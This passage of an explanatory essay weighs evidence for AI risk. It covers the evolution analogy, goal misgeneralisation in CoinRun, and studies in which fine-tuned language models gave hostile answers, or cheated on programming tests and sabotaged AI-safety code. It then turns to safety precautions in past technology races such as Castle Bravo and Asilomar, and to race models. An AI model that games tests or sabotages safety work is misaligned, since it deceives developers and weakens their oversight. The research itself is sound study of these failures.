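He estimates the effect by supposing that a brain makes two small updates a second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates, while natural selection makes one. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Equating one brain update with one generation of selection is very crude, but the gap is so large that the estimate could be far off and still support his point.

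Pope thinks AI development doesn't waste learning in this way. Developers use most of their computing power to train one large model, which keeps what it learns. They don't run billions of learning steps, delete the result and keep only a slight change to the starting conditions. To repeat the human leap, he says, a developer would have to give a learning process billions of times more resources than the process supervising it, and then let it run unchecked. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly, for example by doing AI research, but he expects the change to be less abrupt and easier to study in advance.

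Culture is probably a large part of the explanation, but may not be all of it. Chimpanzees and whales also pass some skills to their young without building anything like a city, so something about humans let human culture accumulate. A reader of Pope's essay also noted that farming societies later pulled far ahead of other human groups, although both already had culture. The reader suspected that this second leap had more to do with general facts about intelligence than with a single bottleneck.

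The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argued that AI systems doing AI research would closely resemble humans working out how to teach other humans, which Pope credits for humans' leap in ability. He also argued that if humans had gained their abilities gradually over millions of years and had consciously tried to spread their genes, people would surely have found that reassuring about AI. If so, he reasoned, the actual history must be at least slightly worrying.

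That refutes the claim that evolution provides *no* evidence, but the evidence could still be weak. Suppose someone thinks a sudden leap in AI has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. They think the human leap should double those odds if Pope's explanation is wrong or incomplete, and leave them unchanged if he is right. If they are 80% confident in his explanation, they should multiply the odds by about 1.2, which raises the probability from 20% to 23%. People who find his explanation less convincing should raise their estimate by more.

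Steven Byrnes gives a more specific reply in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Human brains are basically the same as they were 100,000 years ago, but humans have since invented mathematics, biology and nuclear weapons without anyone outside humanity giving them larger brains or better textbooks. When Byrnes was writing in early 2025, by contrast, AI models had improved because people gave them more layers, new data and new training methods. He said that no publicly available model could generate ideas, discard the bad ones and keep building on the rest indefinitely. He thinks the leap in capabilities will come when some system can do this.

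Pope believes that AI has already had its equivalent of the cultural leap, because training accumulates knowledge. Byrnes disagrees, because people still direct the accumulation. He expects the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and fears that developers will waste that time. He also says that nobody can be sure from the behaviour of current models how their successors will behave after the change. Soares admits that his view has a similar drawback, since people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. Both men may still be right, but their case depends more heavily on the disputed comparison as a result.

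### Could the learner have understood the goal?

Pope also objects to the argument about goals, in which people often describe the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. Modern people grow up in the modern world, and their tastes come from old innate drives and a lifetime of learning among supermarkets and contraceptives. Pope concludes that ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs, so the difference between them doesn't show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

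Mowshowitz accepts the description but finds it no more comforting, because a system's goals would then depend on details of training that developers keep changing. Shah makes a similar point about new versions of a model. Both points are fair reasons for caution, but they are different arguments from the original one.

Ben Garfinkel raises another difficulty with the analogy. Early humans had no concept of passing on genes, so natural selection could only favour drives like hunger and lust, rather than a direct desire to pass on genes. Language models, by contrast, learn from vast amounts of human writing before developers start rewarding them for good behaviour, so they already have concepts like honesty and helpfulness that the rewards could train them to act on.

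Soares answers that people can now understand genetic fitness and still don't adopt it as their goal. This shows that understanding a goal isn't enough to make someone want it. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a language model can learn to imitate friendliness without becoming friendly, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

Neither point fully answers Garfinkel, because humans learned about genes long after selection had given them other desires, whereas a language model learns about honesty *before* the training meant to make it honest. Evolution offers no example of that order. One reader of Soares's post observed more generally that any solution to alignment will use at least one difference between AI and evolution, so pointing to humans can't show that a particular solution will fail.

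### An agent that ignored the coin

Researchers can test directly whether a system learns the goal its training rewarded. An early demonstration used CoinRun, a video game described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of each level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward only for collecting the coin at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels of this kind, then tested it, without further training, on levels where the coin was somewhere else. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent kept its ability and pursued the wrong goal, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

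The researchers made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time. The agent's training also used a second component, called a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and the coin had no noticeable effect on its estimates. The critic had therefore learned a different wrong goal from the component that chose the agent's moves.

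Another experiment rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level would collect them anywhere in the level. Adding more levels without varying the coin's position is less useful. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, researchers trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels in which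 the coin was always at the right, and it still learned the wrong goal.

Pope's objection about separate training runs doesn't apply to CoinRun, because the same trained agent faced both kinds of level. However, the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory of Hubinger and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues say they didn't show that the agent was running a search of its own, and a simple habit of moving right would explain most of what it did. The remedy also requires developers to know what to vary, which is easy with one coin but much harder with a system that handles millions of different requests.

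### Unintended goals in language models

Language models make a better test of Garfinkel's objection because they do have the relevant concepts. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. On a broader set they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. A version of the study that *Nature* published in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50% in some tests.

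The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user said the code was for a security class. That model didn't become hostile. Since the code was the same, the difference must come from what the requests implied about the assistant's reasons for writing it.

In that study, the researchers chose bad examples on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic instead let a model discover bad behaviour for itself. They first taught it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early so that it appears to pass. They then rewarded it on real training tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it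 to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but it kept misbehaving in some tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated almost whenever it could, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

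These results support part of each side's case. Training produced unintended and harmful behaviour in models that had accurate concepts of what people wanted, so having such concepts, which Garfinkel emphasises, does not guarantee safety. But those concepts strongly affected what the models learned. A sentence of explanation changed how a model generalised from the same behaviour, and nothing similar could have happened in natural selection or CoinRun. The failures also happened partly because the Anthropic team knowingly rewarded the model for cheating.

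### Is the comparison still needed?

Experiments now show that training can produce aims developers did not intend, so that claim no longer needs support from evolution. The experiments are also more convincing, because researchers can change one condition at a time. The comparison with evolution has still been useful for suggesting what to test. Langosco and colleagues noted that people care about food and love, which bring rewards sooner and more often than having many descendants does. They expected AI systems to prefer similarly convenient substitutes for the intended goal, and the agent that hoarded keys fits that expectation.

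Unlike the experiments, evolution offers a case where ability grew enormously and goals failed to keep up. But it is only one case, and researchers dispute what in it corresponds to AI. Measuring whether methods for aligning AI keep working as models improve would provide better evidence. As a start, Pope listed eight such methods and eleven recent advances in ability, and suggested picking one of each at random to see whether the advance makes the method less effective. He expects the advances to interfere little with the methods. These tests can't cover abilities that no system has yet, which is where Soares expects the methods to fail. But developers could repeat the tests with each new model to see whether the methods are getting weaker.

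## Did earlier races to build dangerous technologies keep their safety precautions?

Unlike evolution, AI development has engineers who can check their work or slow down. Skeptics often cite earlier technology races as a reason to doubt that they will. In such a race, each developer gains by finishing first and so is tempted to spend less on safety. Models of racing can explain why precautions might suffer, but we need historical evidence to tell whether they did.

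The online essay *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* quotes a warning from Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI. He wrote that scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, thought a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and tested one anyway. He fears that rivals in AI will take similar risks. That test is one of the better examples of precaution in a race, but several later cases support his worry much more strongly.

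### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what it would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide fast enough. If a bomb started this reaction, the energy might heat more air and fuse more nitrogen until the reaction had spread around the world. Teller told Web of Stories, an archive of recorded interviews, that the oceans were not the concern because they contain too little of the heavy hydrogen that could react.

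J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, went to see his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that the two men thought experiments would be necessary to rule out a runaway reaction. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him. But the project relied on calculation, and nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first bomb test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945.

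The best-known version of the calculation is a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the test. They compared how fast hot air would lose energy with how fast fusion would supply it:

*safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production*

If the factor is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out. The air cools because fast nuclei pass energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so they carry the energy away from the hot region.

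When the three physicists were unsure of a number, they chose one that made the danger look worse. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse every time they met with enough energy, and that each fusion would release as much energy as any likely reaction could. On these assumptions, energy losses were thousands of times greater than energy gains at lower temperatures. The ratio fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6.

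The factor fell that low only at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, whereas Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb of the time could heat the surrounding air to about a million degrees. The reaction would also have needed a ball of air about 57 metres in radius at the higher temperature, since the particles carrying the energy would escape from a smaller one. By the online essay's estimate, the Trinity bomb fell short of heating such a ball by a factor of about 100 million.

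Bethe also had evidence that didn't depend on the calculation. The elements common in air and water are also common in stars, where temperatures reach 20 million degrees. If their nuclei reacted readily at that heat, the stars would already have used them up. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' knowledge of temperatures inside stars also came partly from theory.

The physicists acknowledged that some questions remained open. Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had required longer extrapolations from known facts. The 1946 report ended by calling further work "highly desirable", since the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions,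 without telling the young scientists who used it what the data were for. Wiescher and Langanke say the measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than assumed in the report.

The physicists identified the danger three years before the test and took it seriously. The race against Germany may explain why they did not wait for experiments, but Bethe's result had also convinced most of them that experiments were unnecessary. The precaution they did take occupied a few people for some time and caused no delay.

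### Three chances in a million

The story that they knowingly accepted a small chance of ending the world comes largely from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe was more than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. He also recalled that Compton had never seen the calculations.

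*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes a more basic objection, that it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. Physicists can calculate whether hot air loses energy faster than it gains it, but that comparison doesn't yield a probability. A figure like Compton's would have to measure confidence in the argument. Someone could, for example, get three in a million by multiplying two guesses: a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contained a serious mistake, and a 3 in 1,000 chance that the air would ignite if the argument was wrong.

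It's also unclear whether a three-in-a-million risk would have been acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting anyone born later. Almost none of those people had a say in the decision, and most had never heard of the bomb.

### The calculation that went wrong

Bethe had written in 1946 that any improved bomb would need a new safety analysis before its test. Improvements came quickly because the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and President Truman responded by speeding up work on the hydrogen bomb. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the predicted yield at 6 to 7 megatons (equivalent to 6 to 7 million tons of TNT). The actual yield was 15 megatons.

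Brookings' *Castle Bravo* blames the designers' misjudgement of the fuel, in which only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. A neutron that strikes lithium-6 splits it into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very easily. The designers counted on this reaction but expected little from the rest of the lithium, which was lithium-7. But the fastest neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, which produced more tritium without using up the neutrons. The philosopher Toby Ord remarked that Los Alamos made two major calculations about fusion and got one of them wrong.

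A calculation can be wrong about many things and still be safe to rely on if all its errors exaggerate the danger. Konopinski and his colleagues didn't know how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the worst. By contrast, the best estimate of Bravo's yield left out most of what lithium-7 could do.

But the wrong yield may not be the main reason that Bravo harmed people. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), a history for the American Defense Threat Reduction Agency, cites a message sent eleven days before the test in which the designers gave an upper limit of about 15 megatons. They did not expect that yield but thought safety planners should allow for it. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the upper estimate as only 8 megatons. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the agency, so neither was an outsider, but they cite a specific document.

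Kunkle and Ristvet argue that radioactive fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the predicted yield. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud nearly as high and wide. They attribute the islanders' exposure to a faulty fallout forecast. At a briefing the night before, planners saw that some winds might blow towards Rongelap Atoll, but judged that fallout would take 12 to 15 hours to get there and that none should arrive. Fallout from the highest part of the cloud landed there within hours.

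Planners had been more careful in 1952, before the first multi-megaton test, than they were in 1954. Since they had no idea how the fallout would behave, they moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. Instruments then detected surprisingly little fallout, which may have made an evacuation seem unnecessary in 1954.

Bravo's planners also knew that exploding a device on a barge in deep water, rather than on a reef, reduces fallout because it throws up less coral. They used barges for four of the six tests in the series, but they put Bravo on an artificial extension of an island because its measuring instruments needed solid ground, and the purpose of the test was to get good measurements.

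The Bravo test exposed about 665 islanders to excessive doses of radiation. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) reports that Rongelap became uninhabitable. Fallout covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its 23 crew members died that September. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission told reporters that the wind had shifted. The Air Force officers who had forecast the weather for the test protested to their commander, because their forecast had been accurate within the normal margin of error. Public anger over Bravo contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

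Some caution survived the race. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, distrusted the yield estimates and kept aircraft far enough away to be safe in an explosion of more than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives. After Bravo succeeded, Ogle and a colleague cancelled the test of another huge device, already on the site, because they no longer needed the result. But the islanders, who had no part in the project or vote on it, got less protection than its aircrews.

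### Keeping bombs ready and keeping them safe

Once both sides had hydrogen bombs, they also competed over readiness. A bomber on the ground might not survive a surprise attack, so the American air force kept some in the air with live weapons on board. On 24 January 1961, one of these aircraft broke apart near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of nearly 4 megatons each. Three of the eight crew members died. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps needed to arm it. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

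Engineers have since disagreed about how close the bomb came to exploding. One of its safety devices worked, but the aircraft's breakup had defeated the others, which should have withstood that sort of accident. The government told the public at the time that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. Jones's assessment stayed secret until the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained and published it in 2013.

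The flights continued for another seven years. Bombers crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and both accidents scattered plutonium. The air force then stopped keeping armed bombers in the air. By that time the United States had hundreds of missiles in silos and on submarines, so it gave up much less by grounding the bombers than it would have in 1961.

Coded locks followed a similar course. They prevent a weapon from working until someone enters a code that higher authorities control. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft with little more than a lone sentry to stop anyone from using them. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962. Many officers resisted their wider use because a lock might block a legitimate launch if communications failed during a war. American missile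 submarines had no comparable system until the 1990s.

A lock is also useless if its users bypass it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 the air force set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would slow a launch. The air force has denied this. The dispute shows how hard it was for outsiders to learn whether a precaution was in use.

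In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined this record and compared two theories about organisations that run hazardous technology. The first holds that they can do so with almost no accidents if their leaders put safety first, install backups, train people thoroughly and learn from mistakes. The second, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems where parts interact in unexpected ways and there is little time to intervene. Sagan found more support for Perrow's view.

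In one of his examples, from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a safety alarm created a new danger. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off a different alarm, which signaled pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

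Sagan also doubted that such organisations learn reliably, because people who report a mistake may take the blame for it. His critics can reply that the United States has handled tens of thousands of nuclear weapons without an accidental nuclear explosion. That record is remarkable, and it means many precautions worked. But an organisation with a 1% chance of such an explosion each year would still have about a 60% chance of going 50 years without one, so the record can't rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable.

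### Two fatal spacecraft in 1967

The United States and the Soviet Union were racing to reach the Moon when each lost a crew, within three months of each other. On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside the Apollo 1 spacecraft on its launch pad. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, which makes many materials burn fiercely. A fire started, probably from an electrical fault, and the crew couldn't open the hatch because it swung inwards and the pressure inside held it shut.

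Engineers knew that pure oxygen was dangerous, and a manager at General Electric had warned NASA about the risk of a cabin fire a few months earlier. But a system that mixed oxygen with nitrogen would have been heavier and more complicated, and NASA had used pure oxygen on sixteen earlier crewed flights without a fire. Laplace's rule of succession still gives a 1 in 18 chance of failure after sixteen successes. NASA did not class the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel.

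A Soviet trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, had also died in 1961 after a fire in a test chamber filled with oxygen-rich air. The Soviet government hid his death until the 1980s. Earlier disclosure might have helped the Americans, but they had already had fires in similar chambers of their own, so their problem was less a lack of information than a lack of reason to act.

On 23 April 1967, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, a new type of spacecraft. All three uncrewed test flights had gone badly. One craft destroyed itself after controllers could not bring it down properly, another's rocket exploded on the pad, and the third came back with a hole in its heat shield. The historian Asif Siddiqi describes strong political pressure to fly, since no cosmonaut had been to space for two years while the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions. Komarov's parachutes failed,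 and he died when the capsule hit the ground. A second craft, due to launch the next day with three men, had the same fault and stayed on the ground only because of earlier trouble with Soyuz 1.

Both countries then paused crewed launches, NASA for more than 20 months after the fire and the Soviet Union for 18 months. NASA fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed flammable materials and put a nitrogen mixture in the cabin for launch. It still landed people on the Moon in July 1969, ahead of Kennedy's deadline, so it had had time to take these precautions earlier, although its managers could not have known this in 1966. The Soviet delay also meant that NASA lost less ground by waiting, but the two countries had not coordinated their pauses.

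### A public pause and a secret weapons programme

Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments before anyone had died. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and some feared accidentally creating a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Nearly all laboratories seem to have complied, even though they were competing to publish first.

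About 140 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Nobody could calculate the danger, so they matched the strictness of the precautions to the apparent risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the American government turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

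The pause had several advantages that weapons programmes lacked. It lasted months and postponed only some experiments. Scientists had to publish their methods to get credit, so anyone who broke the pause would have revealed it, and a government agency could cut off their funding. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left out the people most likely to make a dangerous organism on purpose.

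The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar and had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force a month after the meeting. Yet it was already setting up a huge secret programme to develop them, partly with the new genetic methods. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, but according to Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before moving to the United States, he and his colleagues believed they were racing a secret American programme doing the same work.

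In April 1979, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and in the 1980s some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then visited the city with a team, and in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) they mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about 4 kilometres downwind of the laboratory. They estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores.

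According to Alibek, who heard the account second-hand, a worker removed a clogged air filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. The precaution was simple and cheap, and everyone involved knew that anthrax kills. The government denied having the laboratory, so it could not investigate the accident openly. The programme moved much of its anthrax production to Kazakhstan and continued for over a decade.

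### When precautions survived

| Case | Could people calculate the danger? | What the precaution would cost | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the air | Yes, by assuming the worst where they were ignorant | Some physicists' time | Kept, although experiments came later |
| Castle Bravo | Only in part, because fallout was poorly understood | An evacuation, or worse measurements | Skipped for the islanders |
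| Bombs on alert | Not reliably | Slower or less certain retaliation | Delayed for years |
| Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 | No, but there were clear warnings | Months of delay | Adopted after the deaths |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Months of delay to some research | Kept, then relaxed |
| Soviet anthrax | The germ was well understood, human error less so | A filter, or giving up the weapon | Failed, and the work continued |

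Much of this happened because the competitors accepted precautions that hardly slowed them down and resisted ones that threatened what they were competing for, whether that was data, readiness or a launch date. But that doesn't explain the missing filter, and after the fire NASA accepted a long delay that it had not been willing to risk before.

Being able to calculate the danger mattered less than one might expect. The biologists at Asilomar acted cautiously without any figures, while the planners of Bravo trusted their forecasts too much. A calculation helps when people can check that it includes every important process, which the physicists could do much better for heat escaping from air than for fallout.

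Secrecy did more consistent damage. Governments kept quiet about Goldsboro, Bondarenko and Sverdlovsk, so outsiders could not learn from the failures or demand changes. The world learned of Bravo's fallout only because the *Lucky Dragon* sailed home to Japan. By contrast, the astronauts died in a programme that the public was watching, and NASA published the findings of its investigation within three months. Failures seem to get fixed faster when they are public, though it may also have mattered that the astronauts, unlike the people of Rongelap, were national heroes.

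It is harder to show that *racing* caused the failures, because similar ones happen without a race. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, long after the Moon race, after managers launched it in cold weather despite their engineers' warnings. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the building. Schedules, overconfidence and poor maintenance can undermine precautions in any organisation. Competition probably makes these problems worse, but a few famous episodes can't show by how much. Historians also remember disasters and dramatic successes better than projects where routine precautions worked, so these cases aren't a fair sample for estimating how often precautions fail.

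### Why survival proves so little

Humanity has survived every past race, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because people can only look back on races that left somebody alive. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each run five races, with a 10% chance of extinction in each race. About 590 survive all five. Historians in all 590 find that their civilisation survived every race, and some conclude that races are safe. If the chance of extinction were only 0.1% per race, about 995 would survive, and their historians would find exactly the same record. Philosophers call this a selection effect, because the way we get the evidence filters out one possible result, extinction.

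Philosophers disagree about whether survival should count as evidence about the risk. Some argue that it shouldn't, because survivors were certain to observe it whatever the risk was. John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports the opposite view. Fifty marksmen aim at a prisoner and all miss. He couldn't have observed anything else, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose.

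Survival is only weak evidence that the risk was low, even if Leslie is right. Suppose someone initially thinks the 10% and 0.1% risks per race are equally likely. The probability of surviving five races is about 59% at the higher risk and 99.5% at the lower one. By Bayes' theorem, survival then raises the probability of the lower risk from 50% to only about 63%. On the other view, the probability stays at 50%.

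The selection effect is much weaker for smaller disasters. If the bomb at Goldsboro had exploded, the fallout would have endangered millions of people, but many historians would have survived to write about it. Fewer might have survived a war that began by mistake. Near misses and limited accidents are therefore better evidence about the risks of racing than the fact that we survived, provided that the people who know about them keep records and eventually release them.

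Understanding how a disaster would happen is better still. The main evidence that Trinity never endangered the atmosphere comes from later measurements of how nitrogen behaves, which would be just as reassuring if nobody had ever tested a bomb. No similar measurement exists for the risk that a false alarm will start a nuclear war, so estimates still depend on incidents like the one at Duluth.

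## Does the record of those races apply to AI?

Rohin Shah thinks AI differs in an important way from the nuclear standoff, which people often think of when they apply this record to AI. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he doubted that competition would push companies to build ever more powerful systems despite safety failures. He said nuclear deterrence depends on being able to hurt the other side, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm whoever caused it. He thought that even two countries convinced that the first to build human-level AI would "win the universe" would take far fewer risks, because extinction is worse than losing.

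A reader of the interview objected that mutually assured destruction, the usual name for the standoff, describes exactly this situation. Neither superpower wanted a nuclear war, because neither would have survived it. Yet both practised brinkmanship, risking shared disaster to make the other side back down, as in the Cuban missile crisis. If fear of their own destruction didn't stop governments from taking such risks, it might not stop AI developers either.

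Shah replied that he had explained himself badly, and that the comparison depends on what happens if only one side uses the technology. A country that fires a nuclear weapon at an unarmed enemy isn't harmed by its own weapon, so each side had a reason to arm first. A developer that releases an AI system it can't control is destroyed along with everyone else, so it gains nothing by releasing it alone. Shah thought AI therefore lacks the incentive that caused the nuclear race, and that the brinkmanship that followed is very little evidence about AI.

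The reader accepted that this differed from the original race for the bomb, but still thought brinkmanship showed that governments sometimes endanger themselves and everyone else for strategic reasons. Shah agreed, but thought this happened mostly where one side could gain by using a weapon alone.

Shah is right about a system that everyone knows to be fatal, since nobody would build it. But developers are deciding how much risk to accept in a system that would be extremely valuable if it worked. The first company to build one could take most of the profit while everyone shared the danger, so a company might neglect safety even though it would gain nothing from a disaster.

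### A race that anyone can lose for everyone

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and four quantities determine what they do:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *m* is the spread of ability. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and *m* (the paper uses the Greek letter µ). When *m* is large, ability matters more than cutting corners.
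- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its ability minus its safety, *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, including the one that caused it, which is the feature Shah found reassuring.

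Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*m*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *d* × *s* × *e*/*m*. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *d*/*n*. Nobody has a reason to change course when the gain equals the cost:

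*s* = *m* ÷ (*n* × *e*), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

With *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a race between two teams and one third in a race among three. If *e* is 0.5 instead, each team in a two-team race chooses complete safety.

The two teams with *e* = 1 would both be better off if both were careful. At complete safety, each would have a 50% chance of winning without a disaster, compared with the 25% chance each has at a safety level of 0.5. But if one team stays at complete safety and the other drops to 0.9, the less careful team wins 59.5% of the time, and its chance of winning without a disaster is 0.595 × 0.9, or about 54%. That is higher than 50%, so the team has a reason to be less careful, and its rival then has a reason to do the same.

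Competitors therefore won't necessarily be careful just because a disaster would hurt them all. They also have to see disaster as much worse than losing, or have little to gain by cutting corners.

Information makes things worse. The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's, which produce these chances of disaster when *m* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
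|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

A team that learns it is weak takes more risks, because it will rarely win without them. When every team's ability is public, the leader also takes risks if the second team is close behind. Two mildly hostile teams are therefore completely safe only if neither knows anything about its own chances of winning.

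Several assumptions in this model are unrealistic. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to the others. Every step towards safety slows a team by the same amount, and the teams know exactly how dangerous each choice is. In *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader wanted to add a government regulator to the model. Another comment was that developers would need some safety just to make a system work in the real world, so precautions might offset some of the delay they cause.

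Shah also objects in his interview that the AI race has no finishing line. He expects AI to keep improving, with one side somewhat ahead of another, and would be surprised if the first human-level system gave its owner a decisive advantage. If he is right, coming second is much less bad than the model assumes when *e* is 1, and companies have less reason to take risks. But what a company's leaders believe matters too, because they can race for a decisive advantage even if there isn't one to win.

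### When fear of disaster is enough

Real companies can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this continuously. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by staying level with safety knowledge.

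Suppose that a firm's profits grow at rate *a* as its own capability increases and shrink at rate *b* as its rival's does. What the firms do depends on how likely a disaster is when they race:

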